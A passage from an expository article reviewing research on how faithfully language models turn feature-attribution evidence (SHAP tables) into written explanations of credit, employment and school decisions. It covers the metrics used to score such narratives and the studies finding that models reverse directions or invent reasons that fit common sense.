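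The language models may have guessed the right reasons, since most people know roughly when a household uses more electricity. The factorial study did not compare the guesses with the attributions. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for loans in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*. They trained two models on records of 39,239 borrowers: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They then asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash which inputs had mattered most for individual borrowers.

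The language models almost always returned the right top inputs when the prompt contained the correct ranking, but their answers generally matched the attributions poorly when they had to work out the ranking themselves. A few worked examples helped with the logistic regression but not consistently with XGBoost. So when a language model guesses the reasons for a credit decision, its explanation can sound informed but be wrong.

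Geng and colleagues asked for a ranked list in a strict format, so their good result shows only that language models can copy a ranking. There are many more ways to lose the ranking when writing a paragraph.

### When a summary changes the reader's choice

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego studied what happens when people read a language model's summary instead of the original. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, they report that the summary's sentiment differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases, averaged over all the models they tested. The sources were free text, such as product reviews and news interviews, rather than tables of attributions, but the models still had to choose what to keep and how to word it, as they do when explaining structured evidence.

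In an experiment with 70 people, some read original reviews of products such as headsets and radios, while others read summaries. The summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The figure in the abstract's phrase "32% more likely" is the gap in percentage points, and the relative increase was about 62%.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers chose examples with extreme changes in framing, such as from negative to positive. The 84% therefore does not describe the effect of a typical summary. Such changes were rare in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), which tested four models. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of product-review summaries turned a negative review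 into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6.2% to 21.2%, so the models toned down praise more often than they invented it. Most of the models in both versions were small, and all are far behind today's best.

The experiment shows that a large change in framing can change what people intend to do. Its participants didn't read an ordinary sample of summaries, so it doesn't measure how much the smaller shifts in an ordinary narrative matter.

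### Charts mislead too

Supporters of narratives can fairly reply that plots and numbers can mislead readers too. In Martens and colleagues' survey, only 33.8% of participants picked the right summary of a credit assessment when shown a SHAP plot. Truss and colleagues cite research in which people misjudged the size of attributions and confused explanations of one prediction with explanations of the whole model. They also describe a study in which people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted trust in numerical explanations.

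Even a simple display can distort readers' sense of what is important. Explanations of a text model's output often highlight the words that influenced it, with stronger colour for greater influence. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues asked crowdworkers how important they thought particular words had been to the model. The highlighting showed this directly, yet irrelevant properties such as word length affected the responses. Using bar charts instead, or adjusting the colours to correct for the misreadings, reduced some of the distortion.

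A fair comparison between narratives and charts has to allow for readers misreading charts. But mistakes are easier to correct with a chart. Someone who misreads a bar can look again, or a colleague can point out the mistake, because the evidence is still on the page. An applicant who receives only a narrative, as in Van den Bulck and colleagues' credit example, can't check it against the attributions. A chart's design is also the same for every case, which is why Schuff and colleagues could estimate its distortions and adjust for them. A language model may stress savings in one letter and play them down in the next, which would make its distortions harder to adjust for.

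### When a table or template is enough

Martens and colleagues compared stories with plots, and Truss and colleagues compared charts with and without text. Neither study included a fixed template, in which a program inserts the names and numbers into sentences that a person wrote in advance. The 50-point gain in comprehension may therefore come from using words at all, and a template uses words too. For the invented loan, it might produce this:

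> Three factors raised your estimated risk of default. The length of your loan counted most (20 percentage points), followed by your low savings (9) and your recent credit enquiries (5). Two factors lowered it: your long employment (3) and your housing (1).

This is a little stiff, but it answers the question that readers of the SHAP plot found hard, and the program can sort the factors by size every time. A template like this probably works as well as a language model when there are few inputs and every reader has the same question, as with loan refusals.

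Specialists may not need even the template. Six of the data scientists in Martens and colleagues' survey thought the stories added little, because the plot and table already presented the same information more efficiently.

A language model is more useful when the material varies too much for anyone to write the sentences in advance. For example, it can group dozens of related inputs under one heading or answer a follow-up question, which Zytek and colleagues see as a natural next step for narratives. They also suggest showing readers a chart instead whenever the grader gives a narrative a low score.

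Cost is rarely a reason to choose a template over a language model. Zytek and colleagues spent about 0.4 cents generating and grading each narrative. The template's advantage is that a person can check its wording once, and every applicant whose loan length counted most will then read about the loan length first.

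## How emphasis is measured

A bank that sends thousands of letters needs a way to check their emphasis without having someone study each one. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues devised a method in which a second language model, the *extractor*, turns the narrative back into a table, and ordinary code compares it with the original table.

### From prose back to a table

The extractor receives the narrative, a description of the data, and the name and meaning of every input to the predictive model. It does not receive the attributions, so it can't copy the right answers. For each input that the narrative mentions, it returns an importance rank, a sign (+1 or −1) for the direction of the effect, and the input's value for this person. The ranking ignores direction, so a factor that lowered the risk by 10 points ranks above one that raised it by 5.

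The SHAP values for "will default" and "will repay" are equal in size but opposite in sign, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told the writing model to describe every effect in relation to the same outcome. A narrative may also contain several figures for one input. The invented bank's letter gives both the applicant's savings of €400 and the average of €3,000, and an extractor could pick the wrong one. In their extraction prompt, Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore forbid using averages as the applicant's own values.

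Code then works out an accuracy score for rank, for sign and for value, each with the same formula:

$$XA = \frac{\sum_{x_j \neq \varnothing} \delta_{x_j,\,x_j^*}}{n - \sum_{x_j = \varnothing} 1}$$

$X$ stands for rank, sign or value, and $n$ is the number of inputs the extractor found in the narrative. For input $j$, $x_j$ is the extractor's answer and $x_j^*$ is the correct answer. $\delta$ equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, and $\varnothing$ means the extractor found nothing to return. The numerator counts the correct answers, and the denominator counts all the answers.

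A value that the narrative leaves out does not affect its value accuracy score. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues wanted this because they let the writing model choose which figures to give and did not want paragraphs full of numbers. But a narrative that gives only one figure also scores 100% if that figure is correct.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) instead counts a missing value as correct. Suppose a letter gives the right savings, the wrong number of credit enquiries and no figure for the length of the loan. Its value accuracy would be 1/2 under the original formula and 2/3 under this one, so value scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

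### Scoring the bank's letter

The bank's misleading letter never says which factor counted most, so assume that the extractor takes the order of mention as the ranking.

| Factor | Rank in the evidence | Rank in the letter | Direction in both | Value in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 1 | 3 | Raised risk | 48 months |
| Savings | 2 | 1 | Raised risk | €400 |
| Enquiries | 3 | 2 | Raised risk | 3 |

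The letter scores 3/3 for both value and sign accuracy but 0/3 for rank accuracy, so only the rank score shows the problem.

Rank accuracy is a crude score, though. If two factors change places, both are in the wrong position, so one mistake counts as two errors. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest Kendall's tau as a possible refinement. Tau takes every pair of factors and asks whether the letter puts them in the same order as the evidence does:

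$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs in the same order and $D$ the number in the opposite order. A perfect ranking gets +1 and a complete reversal gets −1. The bank's letter has savings and enquiries in the right order but wrongly puts both ahead of loan length, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3.

| Order in the letter | Rank accuracy | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Loan length, savings, enquiries | 3/3 | +1 |
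| Savings, loan length, enquiries | 1/3 | +1/3 |
| Savings, enquiries, loan length (the bank's letter) | 0/3 | −1/3 |
| Enquiries, savings, loan length | 1/3 | −1 |

The complete reversal in the last row has a higher rank accuracy than the bank's letter because savings stays in the middle. It also scores the same as a letter that only swaps the top two. Tau gives all four cases different scores, but Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, He and Martens, and Van den Bulck and colleagues all report rank accuracy.

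Van den Bulck and colleagues give the following averages for narratives about loans, employment, school and law-school admission.

| Writing model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The two most faithful models rarely get a figure or a direction wrong, and most of their errors are in the ranking. Across all five models, 82% of rank errors came from putting the correct top three factors in the wrong order. Swapping two factors lowers a narrative's rank score by two thirds, so if every error were a swap, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rank score of 92.4% would mean that about one in nine of its narratives had two factors swapped.

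People make these mistakes too. When members of Ichmoukhamedov's team wrote 60 narratives, following the same instructions as the language models, their rank accuracy was between 93.6% and 96.6% over four extraction runs. The texts did not change between runs, so the three-point spread must have come from the extractor.

### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking doesn't show how large each attribution is. If the attributions for loan length and savings had been 12 and 11 instead of 20 and 9, swapping the two factors would have misled the applicant far less, but rank accuracy would still be 1/3 and tau +1/3.

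Near ties like this occur in practice. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) shows a loan applicant's five largest attributions. The top two are +0.13 for the amount borrowed and −0.12 for age. The bottom two, for the loan's purpose and the applicant's sex, are both −0.03. A writer who swapped the bottom two would lose two fifths of the rank score, though the difference between them is too small to show at two decimal places.

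Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues mention weighting the scores as another possible extension. One way is to weight each pair in Kendall's tau by the gap between its two attributions. With enquiries at 5 points in both cases, swapping features worth 20 and 9 points gives a score of 0.27, while swapping features worth 12 and 11 points gives 0.86.

Even a weighted ranking does not measure how much space an explanation gives each factor. One simple way to do so is to compare each factor's share of the words with its share of the attributions. This measure is an illustration and does not come from a published study.

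| Factor | Share of the evidence | Share of the words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 0.59 | 0.15 | −0.44 |
| Savings | 0.26 | 0.60 | +0.34 |
| Enquiries | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or about 0.44. The bank would have to move about 44 of the letter's 100 words from savings and enquiries to loan length to match the evidence. Swapping the emphasis on two nearly tied factors adds little to the distance. If a letter matched the evidence except that the top two factors' shares of the words were swapped, the distance would be 0.32 for attributions of 20 and 9, but only 0.04 for 12 and 11.

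Word counts make no allowance for factors that take longer to explain, and they also barely reflect a plain statement of the ranking. If the bank opened its letter with "The length of your loan counted most", the distance would fall only to 0.38, although most readers would now know the main reason. Zero is therefore a poor target for a writer, although a large distance is still a good reason to check a letter again.

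*NEURON* (2026), which presents a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports a "SHAP-Mass Coverage" of 0.942. This score measures which factors a narrative mentions, weighting each by the size of its attribution. If the score were calculated as a simple share of the 38 points in the full loan table, the bank's letter would get 0.89. Without the sentence about loan length it would get 0.37, so the measure would detect that omission. But the score would still be 0.89 if the bank put the three factors in any other order.

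All these scores also depend on the evidence ranking the features correctly. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, explained the same credit-risk model with both SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared 80% of their top ten features, but Kendall's tau between their rankings was only 0.43, which was not statistically significant. With no ties, a tau of 0.43 means that more than a quarter of the feature pairs were in opposite order in the two rankings. A narrative could therefore lose marks for rank when scored against SHAP but gain them when scored against LIME.

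### How reliable is the extractor?

To test whether bad narratives would go undetected, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the four features in each table before GPT-4o wrote about them. The resulting 60 narratives contradicted the real evidence. For every narrative, the extractor, also GPT-4o, returned at least one rank or sign that did not match that evidence.

The team tested the method for false alarms on the 60 narratives it had written. The method flagged eight. On inspection, seven of those contained real mistakes or were too ambiguous to rank, and one was correct. The team assumed the other 52 were correct, which gives one false alarm in 53.

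These results are encouraging, but the first test was fairly easy because a random shuffle usually misplaces several features, and a single error was enough for the method to flag the narrative. With no misses in 60 attempts, the true miss rate for such narratives could be as high as about 5%. A letter that differs from the evidence only in its choice of adverbs would be much harder to judge.

Van den Bulck and colleagues used Grok 4.20 as their extractor because its developer, xAI, had made none of the writing models, and language models tend to favour text from their own family. To test it on real output, they checked 100 randomly chosen narratives by hand and found 94 extractions fully correct. Only one of the six errors concerned which features were in the top three. The others were three wrong values, a wrong sign and a missed probability. The researchers also checked by hand every significant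 difference they reported between social groups.

He and Martens found that rank accuracy depended more on the extractor than sign or value accuracy did. They gave the same 100 narratives to five extractors, several times each. Average rank accuracy ranged from 86.3% with Llama 3.3 70B to 91.1% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The corresponding gap was under two points for sign and 0.3 points for value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same rank accuracy every time, whereas Llama's varied between 84.7% and 87.5%. A difference of two or three points in rank accuracy between two writing models may therefore mean little, especially if the researchers used different extractors.

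Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. In one narrative about a football match, the team's share of possession had "slightly" improved its chances of winning an award, and its shots on goal had given a "minor" boost. The factors were in the right order, but the wording didn't show which one mattered more. When a revised version called possession "the second most impactful factor", the extractor got the ranking right.

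Extractors also respond to wording, not just sentence order. In a narrative about a student, four factors appeared in the correct order, but the sentence about the fourth, past failures, began with "most critically", so the extractor ranked it second. The researchers He and Martens judged this a fair reading and blamed the narrative for the error.

Such errors matter more as the writing improves. He and Martens also had language models revise the 100 narratives for up to ten rounds, with the extractor reporting the remaining errors after each round. At the end, it still marked 27 narratives across the five models as unfaithful, but He and Martens attributed 23 of these to extraction mistakes. A majority vote among five extractors reduced such mistakes but did not eliminate them. In a set of 18 narratives that the vote got wrong, two of the five extractors were right in ten cases, one was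 right in four, and none were right in the other four.

### Why similarity and perplexity miss reversed evidence

Older automatic measures are simpler than extraction. Many compare a text with a reference that a person wrote. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR mainly count the words or phrases that the two have in common, while BLEURT uses a trained language model to estimate how close they are in meaning. Another approach converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

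To test how false evidence affects such measures, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order of the four features in each table and flipped every sign. Language models then wrote narratives from the altered tables. The ranges below cover four writing models and four runs.

| Measure | With the true table | With the reversed table |
|---|---|---|
| Rank accuracy | 82% to 98% | 1% to 6% |
| Cosine similarity to human text | 0.922 to 0.930 | Lower by 0.002 to 0.011 |
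| BLEURT | 0.506 to 0.526 | Lower by 0.009 to 0.025 |
| Perplexity of added reasons | 74 to 103 | From 18 lower to 14 higher |

Rank accuracy fell sharply, but the similarity scores barely changed. Cosine similarity dropped by about as much as it ordinarily differs between writing models (up to 0.008), so a reader could not tell from one narrative's score whether its evidence had been reversed or a different model had written it.

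The reason is that these measures respond mostly to subject matter. A narrative from a reversed table still mentions the same features, values and outcome. "Loan length mattered more than savings" and "Savings mattered more than loan length" contain the same words. A measure that only counts shared words would also give the same score if the bank moved the last sentence of its letter to the top. Embeddings take some account of word order, but they depend mostly on topic. Cosine similarity matched 42 of the 60 human-written narratives to the GPT-4o narrative about the same case, compared with 29 for BLEURT, but finding a text about the same applicant is much easier than telling whether it has the reasons in the right order.

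A bank also rarely has a reference text. Cedro and Martens point out that a person would first have to write a good explanation for each case.

*Perplexity* needs no reference text. It measures how unexpected a language model finds a piece of text:

$$PPL = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

$N$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words), and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues hoped to use perplexity to detect unreasonable claims about why a feature mattered. For one small model, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers altered 47 claims about why a feature mattered by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity fell for only five.

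With the reversed tables, however, perplexity rose for some writing models and fell for others. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues think the models made the false evidence sound sensible, and the models often changed the flipped signs back. He and Martens tried perplexity in a pilot experiment and dropped it because it was uninformative. It wouldn't help with the bank's letter either, because every sentence there is an ordinary thing for a bank to write.

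Perplexity isn't a reliable sign of a good explanation. Cedro and Martens found that text that repeated itself in different words and explained nothing could match or beat real explanations on perplexity and on measures of word frequency. They propose seven new measures of whether an explanation reads as a connected story. One is how much the perplexity rises when the sentences are shuffled, which they expect to be more for a real story than for a list. But none of these measures uses the table of attributions, so a well-told story with the wrong main reason could score highly.

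### Do readers see the same ranking?

Rank accuracy is based on the assumption that a reader would rank the features the same way the extractor does. He and Martens note that the extracted ranks usually follow the order of mention, and they call it intuitive that a narrative goes from the most important feature to the least. That is a reasonable guess about how people read, but readers may instead remember the feature with the longest discussion or the most worrying description.

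Suppose the bank moves the sentence about loan length to the top of its letter and changes nothing else. The order of mention now matches the evidence, so rank accuracy rises from 0/3 to 3/3 and tau from −1/3 to +1. But the word counts have not changed, so the distance based on them stays at 0.44. The letter is now perfect by order of mention but still badly skewed by word count. To decide between the measures, someone would have to ask readers what they thought the main reason was.

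The extraction prompts also force a ranking on texts that may not contain one. An extractor can leave a value blank, but He and Martens' prompt requires a rank for every feature, and Van den Bulck and colleagues' prompt has three numbered places to fill. Neither prompt lets the extractor record that the text gives no ranking or that two features mattered about equally. A letter that explicitly listed its factors in no particular order could therefore score lower because of a ranking it never gave.

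Van den Bulck and colleagues did not study how applicants perceive the narratives. The closest experiments with people used other kinds of explanation, such as the highlighted words that Schuff and colleagues asked people to rate. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated that task with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia, and found that the words next to the rated word affected the answers. If people misjudge importance when colours show it directly, they could easily do so when they have to infer it from prose.

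Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, compared text and chart explanations for a tool that predicts cancer risk. They objectively tested how well members of the public and medical students understood the explanations, and also asked them how well they thought they understood. The text was a fixed list of effects from largest to smallest, with a percentage for each, so the experiment can't show whether readers rely on the order or the percentages.

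A version of Schuff's experiment could test narratives directly. Researchers would give one group the bank's original letter and another the rearranged one, and ask everyone to divide 100 points among the three factors. In the evidence, loan length accounts for 59 points. If readers of the rearranged letter gave loan length close to 59, order alone would be a good guide to emphasis. If they still gave most of their points to savings, a perfect rank score would not show that a narrative's emphasis was right.

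## When the model's expectations override the evidence

In one case that He and Martens studied, a model that predicts exam results had counted a student's lack of family support in the student's favour. The prompt included this attribution, but the language model wrote that the lack of support had hurt the student's chances.

Most people would also guess that family support helps students. A language model has learned from a great deal of text in which it does, and a single plus or minus sign in a table may not be enough to override that. Prompts often make this worse by asking why each factor had its effect, since it is easier to explain why a lack of support would hurt a student than why it would help. This explanation is an inference from the pattern of errors, because the studies of narratives did not examine the internal workings of the language models.

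Editing can introduce the same mistake. In some versions of He and Martens' system, another language model checked each draft for coherence without access to the attributions. Such a checker can't distinguish a correct but surprising sentence from an error, so it could recommend reversing the stated direction of a factor's effect to fit common sense.

### Tables with every sign reversed

In 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used their reversed tables both to check similarity scores and to test how closely four language models followed surprising evidence. The tables explained predictions about football awards, loans and students' results. The researchers reversed the order of the features and flipped every sign, but kept each feature's real value, average and description. An altered table might therefore indicate that scoring five goals reduced a team's chance of winning the man-of-the-match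 award.

The researchers then compared the narratives with the original signs. On genuine tables, the four models had reported between 96% and almost 100% of the signs correctly. A sign has only two possible values, so misreading a flipped sign restores the original one. If the models had followed the altered tables as closely as the genuine ones, they would have matched at most about 4% of the original signs. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B matched about 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 25% and Mistral Large about 16%.

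The models were much more likely to accept the reversed order, since hardly any of their ranks matched the originals. This may be because general knowledge covers the direction of an effect better than its size. Most people know that failing classes is bad for a student, but few have a view on whether past failures should matter more than absences. The scoring also affects the result, because a model that departs from a reversed order may produce another wrong order instead of the original.

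Past failures were also the feature whose direction the models most often got wrong in 320 narratives about students. This fits the idea that the models were correcting unreasonable claims, since failed classes are hard to present as an advantage. Most of the changes also went in the intuitive direction, but Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues point out a confound. The sign of a feature's attribution depends strongly on whether its value is above or below average. If many past failures almost always lowered the prediction in the genuine tables, they almost always raised it in the altered ones, so even a random mistake would restore the intuitive direction.

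So the direction of the changes is weak evidence that common sense caused them. The number of changes is better evidence, because ordinary misreading had affected no more than about 4% of signs.

A paired test could separate the two explanations. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) uses a similar test for questions about databases. It asks each question about both the original database and an altered copy, with code working out the right answer for each. For attributions, researchers could give a language model the same table twice, once with the real feature names and once with neutral labels such as "Factor A". If the extra sign errors disappeared with the neutral labels, the names must have caused them.

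### Learned facts against supplied text

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that their result is related to what other researchers call a *knowledge conflict*, in which the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a question about France that follows the statement "The capital of France is London". It cites earlier work that found language models often stick to what they learned.

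Newer results show that this depends on the model, the subject and the instructions. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked language models about news events and supplied a passage with a false answer. For events from before the models' training cutoffs, which they had probably learned about, GPT-5.1 repeated the false answer 43% of the time and o4-mini 34%, compared with about 80% for three other models. For later events, which the models knew little about, the rates were 92% for GPT-5.1 and 81% for o4-mini.

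Those figures come from a prompt that told the models to resolve any conflict by giving the answer they believed correct. Another prompt told them to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or decline to answer. With that prompt, GPT-5.1 repeated 75% of the false answers about the earlier events, and o4-mini repeated 87%. The results depended heavily on which source the prompt told the models to follow.

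In Lai and Huang's test, a model answers correctly when it relies on its own knowledge instead of a false passage, but relying on that knowledge over the table produces an error when the model is explaining a prediction. A prompt for writing narratives therefore has to make clear that the model should rely on the table for what the predictor did.

### Genuine tables and real profiles

Falsified tables are an artificial test, but Van den Bulck and colleagues found similar behaviour with genuine attributions, in narratives that five language models wrote in October 2026. They trained a random forest on each of four public datasets, leaving out protected attributes such as sex, age and race. They then treated every estimate above a threshold as an unfavourable decision.

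| Unfavourable decision | Records in dataset | Threshold | People affected in test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refused | 1,000 | 25% chance of being a bad credit risk | 134 of 200 |
| Promotion refused | 1,174 | 40% chance of leaving the job | 125 of 235 |
| Remedial classes required | 649 | 10% chance of failing the school year | 100 of 130 |
| Law-school place refused | 20,427 | 50% chance of failing the bar exam | 585 of 4,086 |

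The study sampled 100 people from each dataset who had received the unfavourable decision, spread as evenly as possible across social groups. Each language model explained all 400 decisions, using the three largest attributions and the person's profile. It did this with the protected attributes in the prompt, with them removed, and with one of them changed. Comparing these versions shows whether a difference between groups comes from the label, such as "female", or from the rest of the profile.

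The table below gives sign accuracy followed by rank accuracy, in percent, for the prompts that included the protected attributes.

| Writing model | Loans | Promotions | School | Law school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0 / 84.0 | 99.3 / 96.3 | 97.7 / 97.7 | 99.3 / 91.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7 / 93.0 | 98.0 / 81.0 | 91.7 / 93.7 | 95.3 / 94.7 |
| Mistral Large | 81.0 / 72.3 | 92.3 / 85.0 | 88.0 / 83.3 | 97.3 / 81.3 |
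| GPT-4o mini | 60.5 / 74.0 | 64.0 / 87.3 | 71.0 / 57.3 | 89.2 / 71.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8 / 70.3 | 71.7 / 79.3 | 72.1 / 63.0 | 92.8 / 78.3 |

Each model copied at least 90% of the values correctly on every dataset. The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Ministral 14B, did much worse on directions. On loans, GPT-4o mini got 60.5% right, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Both small models did far better on the law school dataset, probably because it has few features and because grades and test scores tend to have the effect anyone would expect.

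### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck and colleagues call a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions a *plausible falsehood*. Usually, the model presents a favourable factor as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The smaller models did this with 51% to 59% of all favourable factors, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every decision in the study was unfavourable, so a study of approvals might find the opposite mistake.

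In the loan data, three values that sound bad for an applicant counted in the applicant's favour: having no checking account, having no savings or an unknown amount, and having a credit history labelled "critical". These values accounted for 43% of the loan errors in which a model confused whether a value helped or hurt the applicant. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so only 80% to 94% of the time. A high average accuracy can therefore hide a much higher error rate on surprising evidence, where readers most need an accurate account.

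When Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the "critical" history right, it used the comparison figures in the prompt. For one applicant, it wrote that over 40% of approved borrowers had the same kind of history, which made the surprising direction easier to believe.

The clearest reversal concerned work experience. In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience lowered the predicted chance of leaving in every case, so it favoured the employee. GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, with the explanation that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". An employee who believed this might wait several years before asking again, even though the short work history had helped.

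This mistake affected women more than men, because 53% of the women in the sample had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important factor right for 37% of women and 70% of men. It was right for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of older employees, a similar gap.

The age label itself made almost no difference. When the researchers relabelled the younger employees as older and left the rest of their profiles unchanged, accuracy fell from 34% to 32%. The model applied the same false assumption about experience to everyone, but more of the younger employees had the work history that triggered it. None of the study's 19 significant group differences in faithfulness involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, mainly because those models rarely made the underlying mistakes.

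A model's expectations can change how it ranks factors as well as the direction it gives for their effects. On loans, GPT-4o mini put the checking account first whatever its attribution. The account was the most important factor for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so the model named the right main factor for 90% of men and 65% of women. In the letters it got wrong, the account could still have had a real effect in the stated direction, so the error is one of emphasis, caused by the model's expectations about what should matter in a loan decision.

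### Inventing a reason for the decision

For a third of the students in the sample, the three largest attributions all pointed towards passing, yet the decision was remedial classes. In these cases, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B described favourable factors as risks. For students who had never failed a class, they wrote "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

Such a case can arise when the average student has a 20% predicted chance of failing and one student's three largest attributions lower this by 4, 2 and 1 points. If the other attributions cancel out, the estimate is 13%, which is below average but still above the 10% threshold. An honest explanation would be that the student's main results all helped, but that the school sends anyone with a risk of 10% or more to extra classes.

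The prompt gave the estimate and the threshold, but not the average prediction from which SHAP starts. It also instructed the language model to explain why the student had to take the classes and which features most influenced the prediction. This assumes that the top three features include a reason. Cases where they don't were probably common because the threshold was low, with 100 of the 130 students in the test data above it. The language models still wrote false statements, but the prompt made an accurate explanation difficult to write.

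This situation applied to 44% of students in poor health, compared with 25% of those in good health. When health and the other protected attributes were removed from the prompt, Mistral Large got 83% of directions right for students in poor health and 92% for the others. Ministral 14B got 56% and 75% right.

GPT-4o mini went further and changed the facts in some promotion cases. It replaced an employee's value for a feature with the most common value among promoted employees, then explained why that value was a problem. For employees who had received outside job offers, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. It made such substitutions in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included the protected attributes, and in 20 of 38 when it didn't.

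The need to justify a decision may also explain part of the 2024 result. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues flipped the signs of the attributions but left the rest of the prompt, including the prediction, unchanged. A table that had supported the prediction would then have contradicted it. Some of the models may have changed signs back to make the explanation fit the prediction, even without a strong expectation about the feature itself.

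Both kinds of pressure could have affected an explanation in a credit case that Pratama and Tseng audited. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the predictor estimated a 94% chance of default. Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, explained the high risk by citing the applicant's age, income and plans for a venture, although the attributions showed that all three had lowered the predicted risk. The narrative never mentioned the size of the loan, which had by far the largest attribution and raised the predicted risk.

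Pratama and Tseng attribute the reversals to the model's general expectations about credit, such as that venture lending is speculative and a high income is good. This explains the mistake about the venture but not the one about income, since expecting a high income to be good would have given the right direction. A better explanation for the income mistake is that the model was generating reasons to fit a 94% risk. Pratama and Tseng stress that one case cannot show how often such failures happen.

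### Could the correction be true?

One could defend the language models by saying that their version is often more accurate than the table. People with more experience may well be more likely to stay in a job, and family support probably helps most students. If a predictor learned otherwise from a few hundred records, the narrative may be correcting an error.

But the employee wants to know why this predictor gave a high estimate, and the predictor did not use the corrected version. The explanation needs to say that one to five years of experience lowered the employee's estimate. That can be true even if experienced employees tend to stay, because it describes the predictor rather than people.

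A correction can also hide a mistake in the data. Suppose the invented bank's clerks had entered missing employment records as 40 years, and many of those applicants had defaulted. The bank's model might then associate very long employment with risk. An accurate letter to an applicant who had really spent 40 years in the same job would list this as a mark against them. The applicant could be surprised and complain, and the bank might find the mistake. If the letter presented the long employment as an advantage instead, nobody would see anything odd, and the mistake would remain.

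Language models can be good at finding such defects when that is their task. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a frontier model that could only send queries to a predictor found nearly every flaw the researchers had planted. According to the same study, much of what a flexible predictor contains beyond the established risk factors is noise. A surprising attribution is therefore a good reason to check the predictor before drawing any new conclusion about patients from it. Readers won't know to make that check if the narrative has removed the surprise.

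A stronger defence is that the table may be wrong. Attribution tools rely on approximations, so a sign that contradicts general knowledge about credit is more likely to be an error than one that fits it. But general knowledge may be weak evidence about a single applicant. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, the attribution for income took its more common sign in only 53% of cases, partly because income raised the risk when the loan was large and lowered it otherwise.

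Their model also includes a case where general knowledge would have helped. A previous default ranked sixteenth of seventeen features by average attribution, because the loan grade already took defaults into account. A letter based on the attributions would leave out the default, even though it had affected the outcome through the grade. A language model that mentioned it anyway would be right, but it would probably write the same thing about a lender whose grades ignored past defaults. Lenders should therefore put their grading rules in the prompt instead of relying on a guess.

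A narrative can report a surprising attribution and flag it as surprising. In one of He and Martens' diabetes cases, the coherence checker suggested writing that the patient's age of 29, though younger than average, "paradoxically contributed a small increase in risk". The reader learns what the predictor did and gets a hint that someone should check it.

### Do better models keep the order as well as the direction?

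Van den Bulck and colleagues expect faithfulness to keep improving as models do, but their results suggest that it improves unevenly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about a twentieth as many directions wrong as GPT-4o mini (1.4% against 28.8%), but a little over a quarter as many ranks wrong (7.6% against 27.5%).

These percentages overstate the frequency of ordering mistakes relative to reversed directions, because swapping two factors counts as two rank errors. The table below roughly corrects for this by halving the rank errors for Van den Bulck and colleagues' narratives, which rank three factors, and for the first drafts in He and Martens' study, which rank four.

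| Writing model | Wrong directions | Wrong ranks | Wrong ranks, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Van den Bulck and colleagues* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Mistral Large | 10.3% | 19.5% | 9.8% |
| Ministral 14B | 23.8% | 27.2% | 13.6% |
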